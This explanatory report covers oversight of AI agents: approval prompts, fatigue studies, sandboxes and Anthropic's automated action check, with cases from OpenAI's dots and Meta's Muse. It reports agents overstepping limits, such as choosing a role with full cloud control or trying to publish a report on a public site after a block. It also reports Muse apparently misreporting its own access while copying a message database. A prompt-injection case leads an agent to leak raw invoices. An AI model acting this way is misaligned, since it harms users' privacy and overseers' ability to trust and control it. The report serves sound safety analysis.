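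All these rules treat reading as the safest action. That makes sense for preventing accidents, since reading a file doesn't change it, but it protects privacy much less. According to Search Engine Journal, disconnecting an app from a dot stops new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already saved. At launch, users couldn't view or edit individual memories, and could clear them only by resetting the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. Meta gives Muse users more control, since they can see and edit what the agent remembers, or tell it to forget a particular person.

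### What companies have loosened since 2025

The biggest change is that users no longer have to be present. Watch mode stopped the agent when its user left, while Muse and dots are designed to keep going. A dot's activity view lets the user follow its work and stop or redirect it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. Muse keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, and users can watch it browse. Supervision is now optional, and many people will presumably do little of it, since the appeal of an always-on agent is that it works while they do something else.

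OpenAI's view of suitable tasks has also changed. In mid-2026, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still listed watch mode as a safeguard and advised people against vague requests, such as telling the agent to check their email and "handle everything". A few months later, the company was promoting dots' ability to find work without being asked.

Unlike the 2025 agent, dots start with context from ChatGPT's memory, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains, and learn more as they work. The help page for ChatGPT agent told users to take over the browser whenever a site required a login. Dots can use saved passwords, which spares users that interruption. OpenAI hides the passwords from the model, which limits what a hijacked agent could steal, but such an agent could still misuse an account while logged in to it.

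OpenAI has also given users more say over side effects. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, compares versions of OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Users previously couldn't override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, but now they can. The change may make little difference in practice, because users could already authorise many side effects. Still, it shifts responsibility towards users, as Custom Rules and lasting permissions do.

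Purchases haven't followed this trend. Dots can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which was available only in the US when OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan. Each purchase needs the user's approval and a biometric check such as a fingerprint, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. A dot can also pay with a card the user has saved on a shop's website, if she approves. Muse pays with a single-use virtual card number, so a thief could do little with a leaked number.

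OpenAI has some evidence that its newer models can be trusted with more freedom. In deliberately difficult simulations of office work, with the default confirmation rules in place, OpenAI classed 3% of outcomes as misaligned for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide points out that these figures don't predict how often a dot will misbehave in ordinary use.

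A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures if an always-on agent takes on more work, and models don't improve steadily from one to the next. The day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it hadn't quite met the standard for staying within scope and authorisation, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A company that loosens its rules because one model behaves well may have to tighten them again for the next model.

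### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell a keyboard and other things on Facebook Marketplace. He then complained that the agent had given his home address to someone without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to. His posts spread widely, and David Singleton, a Meta executive, got involved.

According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Robb later explained that he had given the agent permission. When he asked for help with the listing, Muse wrote a template message that included the pickup address. He assumed it would check with him before sharing the address, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse then sent the message to, in his words, "everyone that gave me an offer".

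Robb seems to have thought he was approving a template for use after he had accepted an offer, but his agent treated his answer as covering every buyer who made an offer. Meta assures users that each approval covers only what they approved, but this does little to help a user who misunderstood the request. Sentinel could not have caught the error by comparing the message with Robb's permissions, because the message was within them.

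The word "always" specifies how long a permission lasts, but not what the agent may say, to whom, or at what point in the sale. A clearer question would have been "Send your home address to anyone who makes an offer, without asking you again?" Few sellers would agree to that, though many would let an agent tell every buyer that the keyboard is still available. A time limit wouldn't have solved the problem, since several offers could arrive within an hour.

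Meta promised to make the prompt clearer. It could also let users allow Muse to answer routine questions indefinitely but still require approval for any message containing an address. The seller would face perhaps one extra approval request per item, when he has chosen a buyer and wants to arrange the pickup.

Other products leave more of this work to the user. xAI recommends narrow rules tied to a known action, such as asking before any external email, and warns against broad ones, such as allowing everything in the browser. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot that approval of one message doesn't extend to future messages, and that a budget limits spending but doesn't authorize purchases. It also cautions that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict what a dot can access. To restrict access, the user has to change the app's permissions or disconnect the app.

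### Are these agents still too free?

Several critics of Muse, Meta's AI agent, complain mostly about access and consent. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., had installed Muse on a Mac and an iPhone when it suggested he write an article on a subject he had just been discussing by text with a colleague. He believed he had explicitly denied it access to his messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse told him that it had seen incoming notifications and couldn't read his chat history. Aten then found that it was copying his message database and had reached row 187,462.

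Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten had turned it on. Aten is sure he didn't, and says he never gave Muse the Mac permission it should have needed to read the database. Meta still disputes his account. Aten also argues that even if he did click something without realising what it allowed, the design is bad because a product shouldn't surprise people this way. Robb's experience supports that argument.

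Muse's wrong answer is a separate problem, because Meta tells users that they can ask Muse what it is doing and what it can access. If Aten's account is right, Muse's answer about its own access was false, and he learned the truth only by inspecting his computer. A list of current permissions generated by ordinary software instead of the model would be a better safeguard.

The default setting, "ask for some actions", relies on Muse to recognise which actions are low-risk. Engadget's reviewer objects to this because Meta itself warns that Muse will make mistakes. Javed Hasan, chief executive of the software-security company Lineaje, calls the danger from such assistants "unconstrained at this moment" in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern*. He expects new security tools to restrict agents to the task at hand. In the same month, a security researcher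 found a flaw in Muse, which Meta fixed, and a ZDNet review called Muse the worst agent for privacy. Meta referred IT Brew to its published accounts of Muse's safety and security.

Meta employees had mixed results with the agent before the launch. One said it managed the travel plans for a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others reported that it exposed personal photos despite its guardrails, or that its monitoring tasks turned off unprompted. AI Central, citing Reuters, reports that Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, called errors inevitable and said the team had built every part of the system around safety, security and privacy.

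OpenAI faced similar doubts about the timing of dots, which it launched after a series of incidents in which agents had escaped their intended limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, played down holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was "a little bit worse" on a few evaluations, according to CBS News. OpenAI can reasonably reply that withholding it shows its release standards working, though this doesn't show that the standard for dots is high enough.

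Advertising raises a different concern, because a user who approves a purchase doesn't see how the agent chose the product. Someone approving a $90 coffee maker, for example, doesn't see the $70 model that the agent passed over. Digiday reports that OpenAI has not ruled out advertising in dots, though the company says it is focusing on the product without ads for now and doesn't use information from dots to target ads. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, wants OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any ad shown to an agent.

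These complaints are few for a product that millions of people downloaded within weeks, and journalists and YouTubers are more likely than others to publicise a bad experience. But complaints also undercount privacy failures, because users don't always discover them. Aten discovered the copying because Muse happened to mention a private conversation, and a user whose agent did not mention such a conversation would have had no reason to check for copying.

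Extra approval prompts for purchases wouldn't have helped Aten or Robb, but narrower access would have, and an agent with less access may still be useful. Engadget's reviewer connected Muse to only two outside services, one for music and one for restaurant bookings, where a mistake would do little harm. She still got it to track prices, build a recipe book from saved videos and make a dashboard of her published work. But an agent restricted this way couldn't have invoiced a client or answered her email, the kinds of jobs Meta and OpenAI most want their agents to do.

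## Do approval prompts catch dangerous actions?

Approval prompts catch some dangerous actions, but in the largest test so far, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Smaller studies by independent researchers found refusal rates of 45% to 60%, but their participants had more reason to expect danger.

### What a prompt needs in order to work

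A prompt protects the user only if she reads it, understands what the action would do and has a reason to refuse. A weakness at any of these steps limits the benefit of improving the others. If a user reads half of her prompts, understands half of those she reads and refuses half of the dangerous actions she understands, she will stop one dangerous action in eight. Even if better wording made every prompt clear, she would stop only one in four.

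Researchers studied approval prompts in phone apps long before agents were common. In 2011, just before installing a new app, an Android phone listed what the app could access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during a given installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, so the warnings did help some people.

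An agent's approval prompt can be harder to understand than a list of permissions, because it often shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run setup.py authorises whatever code the file contains.

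Sometimes an approval request looks fine even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to remember how the agent made the file to see the problem.

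Users also approve actions they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds what they would let an assistant do, then had them supervise a simulated one. In one group, the assistant made 56 requests to do something the participant had earlier said it should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Each request described the action in plain language, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of these approvals. Letting an assistant read bank transactions may seem more reasonable when it offers to use them for a trip budget.

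### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code approve nearly everything it asks to do. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and 97% that August. The company takes the August figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. By contrast, it points out, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous one will approve 99.9%. If danger were the only reason to refuse, a user who approves 97% would be refusing too often, since at least 29 of her 30 refusals would be of harmless requests. But she may have other good reasons to refuse, such as preferring a different method. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users could have become less careful or the agent could have proposed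 fewer bad commands.

The rejected plans are better evidence, since they show that users don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a command that runs a routine test. They can reject a plan because they would organise the work differently, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

Users' own accounts suggest that inattention to approval prompts is common but far from universal. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People tend to overstate their diligence, though,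 and these answers don't show whether a careful reader would recognise a dangerous command.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a single permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

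The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the check missed. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The missed commands were apparently harder for people to recognise as well. Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have kept all the interruptions.

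Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more approval prompts.

Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Shorter sessions might have prevented the later 12-percentage-point drop in the share of dangerous commands caught. Testers may have approved so many from the start because they were already used to clicking through such prompts, didn't understand the commands, or felt they had nothing to lose.

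### How far to trust the result

The last of those explanations is a serious problem for the study. The testers didn't own the code and could reasonably assume that a bad command in the test environment would do no lasting harm. A developer about to erase her own database has much more reason to read the prompt. People do catch some dangers in real work. Some of the 52 real cases on which Anthropic tested its check came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. But the company didn't report how many similar actions employees had approved, so a detection rate can't be calculated from these cases.

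Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

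Anthropic, the sponsor, also had an interest in the result, because a company that sells agents benefits when they can work for hours without stopping. It chose both the kind of tester and the test. It published the figures when it made the automated check the default, a change that a later release extended to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). None of this makes the counts wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but its exact size deserves less confidence than its direction.

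Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI security, responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe and that the check is a better solution. He noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

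No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, but two smaller studies measured something similar. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In Yan's study, 34 people approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, and participants refused these 59.6% of the time.

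| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers** | 1,053 paid testers | 20 unpaid volunteers | 34 paid non-programmers |
| **Unsafe or unrequested actions** | 1 per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| **Share refused** | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |

The actions in Yan's study were milder than those in Anthropic's, and participants distinguished sensibly between them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants refused 68% of the unrequested actions other than the phone call.

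The most obvious difference between the studies is how often a request should have been refused. In both smaller studies, more than a third of the requests fell into that group, and reviewing them was the participant's whole job. In ordinary use, dangerous requests are much rarer and arrive while the user is thinking about something else. A developer protecting her own files would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, but there is little reason to expect her to catch 60% of dangerous requests over a full working day.

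### Habituation to warnings

Older research on computer warnings makes Anthropic's result easier to believe. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as something is repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it with brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined, partly recovered overnight and then declined again, so people paid less attention at the end of the week than at the start. In the study's three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also heeded permission warnings less and less.

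The overnight result may help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much near the start of a session. If recovery is only partial, someone who clicked through hundreds of prompts the week before starts the day with less than full attention.

Vance and colleagues also review earlier experiments, including two that closely resemble Anthropic's. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box repeatedly and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. The dialogs had nothing to do with AI agents, and the match with Anthropic's 13.6% is partly luck. But unlike Anthropic, these researchers weren't selling an alternative to the dialog box, and they found much the same weakness.

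*The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, even though they could tell the two apart. An agent that frequently announces its progress could therefore make people pay less attention to its approval prompts. In the experiments, the effect was smaller when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different response.

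Vance and colleagues tested warnings that kept changing their appearance, for instance by adding a symbol, turning red or jiggling. Users heeded these more consistently, and their response was still strong after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from BYU Marriott School of Business, puts the improvement at 20%. Changing the look of an approval prompt may get a user to look at it, but it won't help her understand what setup.py does.

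Hossain and colleagues tried to improve reviewers' understanding instead. Their fullest prompt quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and explained in one statement what the action would do, given the agent's earlier steps. In the auditor example, the prompt included the fact that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People approved 24% of unsafe requests with this prompt, compared with 55% with the conventional one. Most of the gain came from the extra information, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the fullest prompt could be due to chance.

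The better decisions took more effort. Participants took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the conventional one, and rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%. Users who get dozens of such prompts a day might soon start skimming them too, but a 20-minute session is too short to test this.

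Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame how companies design agents rather than careless users. They argue that current products expect people to do their own work while supervising steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They also argue that long use makes people worse supervisors, because they get less practice at the tasks they are supposed to judge. They want developers to slow users down deliberately at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise fatigue. They argue for these proposals but didn't test them on agents. Rotation could suit a company that makes a small number of weighty decisions, but not a freelancer who works alone with a coding agent.

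### When a prompt is worth the interruption

A prompt pays for itself only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the time it takes:

chance of harm × size of loss × chance that the user catches it > cost of the interruption

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1,000 loss, an expected loss of $1. If the user catches 17% of dangers, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, an approval prompt prevents 17 cents of loss on average. Ten seconds of her time at $60 an hour also costs about 17 cents, so the prompt just breaks even. If she catches 5% later in the session, the prompt prevents only 5 cents of loss, for a net loss of 12 cents each time it appears.

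Ten seconds is a reasonable guess for how long a user takes to answer a simple prompt. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request when they had to decide on every action, and Hossain and colleagues' participants took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. Neither figure includes the time the user needs to return to their previous task, or the time the agent sits idle while the user is away.

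Approval prompts are easier to justify when the possible loss is larger. If reviewers catch 5% of dangerous actions, a ten-second prompt about a possible $1,000 loss is worth showing only if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 300. For a possible $100,000 loss, the threshold falls to 1 in 30,000. Even a poor reviewer is therefore worth consulting before an action that could ruin a business. Despite its evidence against routine prompts, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

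The formula treats each prompt separately, but every unnecessary prompt may lead the user to give less attention to later ones. Suppose a session has 100 actions with a total expected loss of $100, $90 of it from ten risky actions. Assume that the user catches 17% of dangers in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and that the risky actions are spread evenly through the session. Asking about every action would prevent about $11 of loss and take $16.70 of her time. Asking only about the ten risky actions would prevent $15.30 of loss and take $1.70 of her time. Fewer prompts would therefore make the user safer, provided that the developer could tell in advance which actions were risky.

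*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, the simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, until it catches only 20% of dangerous ones. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest for review and allowed the rest, 42% got through. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue and says a study of real people is still needed. The assumption of a perfect start also seems generous, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangers from the beginning.

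By the same arithmetic, a slower, more informative prompt is better than a conventional one only when the expected loss from an action is high enough. This estimate uses the detection rates and decision times from Hossain and colleagues' study, again values the user's time at $60 an hour, and assumes that each wrongly refused request takes a minute of her time. For an action with an expected loss of $1, the conventional prompt gains about 10 cents and the fullest one about 6 cents. For an expected loss of $10, the gains are about $4.15 and $6.90. The detection rates come from people who saw a dangerous request half the time, so in ordinary use the stakes would probably have to be higher to justify the extra reading.

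## What can replace repeated approval prompts?

Developers can replace most approval prompts by having the user approve a plan once, confining the agent to a sandbox, or running an automated check on each action. Claude Code offers all three, and users can combine them.

### Approving a plan once

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it can't edit the user's code until she approves the plan. She can ask for changes or rewrite the plan herself in a text editor. According to Anthropic's documentation, when she approves it, she also chooses whether to review each edit or leave the rest to an automated check.

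Suppose a shop owner wants to upgrade the payment software on her website. With ordinary prompts, she might spend ten minutes answering 60 requests, one of which, somewhere in the middle, would alter the table of customers' orders. In a plan, that change might be one line out of five. She could read the plan in three minutes, and she would be more likely to notice the change. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is consistent with this.

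The protection is strong while the agent is still planning. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material they used. A read-only setting, which blocks lasting changes much as plan mode does, cut the attacks' success rate from 8.3% to 0.8%. It also cut the share of legitimate requirements the agents met by 34 percentage points, almost entirely because they couldn't save their changes.

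Once the user approves the plan, it no longer blocks any of the agent's actions. A line such as "remove old order data" leaves the agent to decide which data is old, and few plans cover what to do if the test database turns out to be the live one. The user needs another safeguard while the agent works. Even during planning, in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available, Claude Code instructs the agent not to edit files but doesn't prevent it from editing them.

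Approving a plan in advance doesn't suit some jobs. Someone tracking down a crash can't approve a list of changes before the agent has found the cause, and a plan is hardly worth reviewing if the review takes longer than the job.

### Confining the agent

A sandbox can replace many approval prompts by limiting the damage an agent can do without permission. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but can't use the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. At that rate, someone who answered 100 prompts a day would answer 16, saving about 14 minutes if each prompt took ten seconds.

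That figure counts interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents or how often a task fails because the network is blocked. Zhu and colleagues measured both on two tasks, using six coding products that all ran the same model. Blocking the network cut the attacks' success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of legitimate requirements the agents met by 24.5 percentage points.

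Nearly all of that loss came from the parts of the tasks that needed the network. On purely local code, the agents passed 437 of 480 checks with the network on and 436 with it off. So a programmer reorganising code on her own computer would lose almost nothing, but one whose project has to download a software package might not be able to finish.

Developers can reduce this loss by opening the network selectively. In Claude Code, the agent can name the sites a command needs, and if the automated check approves them, the sandbox allows access to them for that command alone. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. The company allows destinations it expects, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

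Since files were stolen through an approved connection in Claude Cowork, Anthropic has treated approving a site on such a list as permission for the agent to use every function there, including uploading files to other people's accounts.

A sandbox also can't protect what the user puts inside it. An agent with permission to change a project folder can delete the whole folder, so Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent create and edit files but not delete them. The setting would stop the agent from deleting a folder of tax records, but the agent could still fill a spreadsheet with wrong numbers.

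### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic confined each of its main agentic products differently, depending largely on whether the typical user could judge a command.

In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. The commands can't affect the user's computer, so she doesn't have to approve them. But Claude can't keep files after the session ends or open the files on her computer, so it can analyse a spreadsheet she uploads but not reorganise her documents folder.

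Claude Code would be of little use without access to the user's files, commands and network. Anthropic reasoned that most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and already install software from strangers several times a week, so it built a sandbox that allows exceptions. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside, subject to the usual permissions, although users can turn this off. The weakness is that people who can read a command may not do so. In Anthropic's later experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

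Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand commands. The company gives this example:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

An agent might ask a person preparing a budget to approve a command that deletes every file ending in ".tmp" from the current folder and its subfolders. She has no good way to tell whether that is safe, so asking her would only interrupt her. Anthropic instead ran Cowork in a virtual machine that could access only the folder she chose to share and the product's own settings folder, which kept her passwords out of reach. In the original design, no part of the product could grant an exception, so a tired user couldn't approve one by mistake.

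| | Claude chat | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical user** | Anyone | Programmer | Office worker |
| **Confinement** | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| **Must the user judge commands?** | No | Yes, unless an automated check does it | No |
| **What the agent could damage** | Temporary files | The project folder | The shared folder |
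| **Main limit on usefulness** | No access to the user's own files | Network off by default | No access outside the shared folder |

The table leaves out connected services. If a Cowork user links her email, the agent can also do damage there, no matter how well the virtual machine protects her computer.

### What confinement costs

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. For example, if a team's agent starts using a new testing service, the team has to find out which addresses the service uses and allow them. Until then, the agent's tests will fail even if the code is correct.

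Cowork's sandbox could also stop the product from working. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no agent. Anthropic moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of the machine, but still runs the agent's code inside it. The agent can now help fix a startup error instead of freezing. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and sites the code can reach.

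Local tools caused another problem. These are programs on the user's computer that let the agent work with other software, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine, they sometimes broke when it was updated, and they couldn't reach databases running outside it. Anthropic moved them out and now treats them like any other software a user might install, leaving administrators to decide which to allow. This restored useful functions, but the virtual machine doesn't protect against anything the agent does through those tools.

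Companies also couldn't monitor the agent as it worked. Many run security software on employees' computers to detect intruders, but that software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that must be able to inspect everything on its computers might reject the product, even though the isolation makes the agent safer.

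Better logs can recover some of this visibility. OpenAI records the requests its staff give Codex, the approval decisions, the results of each action and any blocked connections. When ordinary security software flags unusual activity, an AI system uses these records to assess whether the agent was doing its job, then sends its analysis to the security team. The team can use the logs to find out why the agent opened a file, which they usually can't learn from a conventional security alert.

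Homemade sandboxes deserve some suspicion too. In Anthropic's experience, the established components it borrowed have held up, but the part that failed in the Cowork theft was a network filter it wrote itself. A small company building an agent will probably do better with standard isolation software than with software it writes itself.

### How auto mode checks an action

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but it doesn't check whether an allowed action is the one the user wanted. For example, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role that would have given full control of the company's cloud account. Any sandbox that let the agent manage access would have allowed this role as well as a read-only one. According to Anthropic, auto mode, Claude Code's automated action check, compared the role with the request and blocked the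 role.

Auto mode mainly reviews commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder. An AI model first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. The agent proceeds if the model allows the action; otherwise, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it gives a final answer.

Anthropic tested this arrangement in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on two sets of dangerous actions.

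| | Quick filter alone | Filter plus slower review |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked** | 8.5%, or 85 per 1,000 | 0.4%, or 4 per 1,000 |
| **Overeager actions missed (52 real cases)** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases)** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review checks only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but can't catch dangerous actions that the filter allowed. Whenever it clears a dangerous action by mistake, it adds to the misses.

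The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real overeager actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The value of the slower review depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much each kind of error costs. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the review prevents about 780 needless blocks for every extra dangerous action it lets through. At 10 cents a block, the review is worthwhile if the average missed action does less than $78 of damage. At $5 a block, that threshold rises to $3,900. When blocks cost little, a developer has less reason to clear them and can use a stricter check.

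In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. A user might have told the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check would treat that as permission for a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

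Under the current documentation, a user who writes "you can force-push" must also name the branch to clear the block. Her permission then covers only that action unless she makes clear that it is ongoing. These rules would have helped Matt Robb, whose Muse agent sent his address to every buyer, but they also make people repeat themselves.

### What happens after a block

A block from auto mode doesn't end the agent's task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The interruption was brief, and she kept the work the agent had already done.

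Letting an agent try another way after a block matters a great deal for long tasks. If every block ended the task, even a false positive rate of 0.4% would be too high. An agent that took 200 harmless actions subject to review would have only a 45% chance of finishing without a false alarm, assuming independent errors. If it could continue after a block, it would need 0.8 retries on average at the same error rate. With the quick filter alone, it would face about 17 needless blocks.

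After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. If a run had no user to ask, the March version ended it at this point, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

Sometimes the agent has no other way to do the job. If the user wants it to put a new version of a website online and a check blocks the release, she must give specific permission, change the settings or do that step herself.

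Many false positives occur because the check lacks information about what belongs to the user's company. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it, so it may block an agent from saving results to the team's own cloud storage. Anthropic lets users and administrators describe trusted services in ordinary sentences, and says that adding a company's code-hosting account and main internal services fixes the most common errors. Claude Code can also draft the list of trusted services from the project and recent commands.

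Auto mode therefore needs configuration too, though people can use it before configuring it. It also adds a short delay to each action it reviews. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team customers for the extra processing. For Enterprise and API customers, separate calls to the check still count towards usage. If Anthropic's server can't return a decision, Claude Code refuses the action, so a technical fault can interrupt harmless work.

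### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a compromise between constant approval prompts and bypass mode, but still recommends using it in isolated environments. The company made it generally available on July 10 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from August 14. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week.

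By November 12, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions. Automated runs with no person present start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and older models don't support it.

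Anthropic's case for auto mode changed over those months. In March, it acknowledged that the feature was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and aimed it at those who would otherwise skip the checks. By August, it was comparing auto mode with review by the average user, who approves nearly everything. That comparison supports making auto mode the default, since most people keep the setting they're given, but it doesn't show that careful reviewers should switch to it.

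### Evidence from real use

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also collected Claude Code sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

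Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

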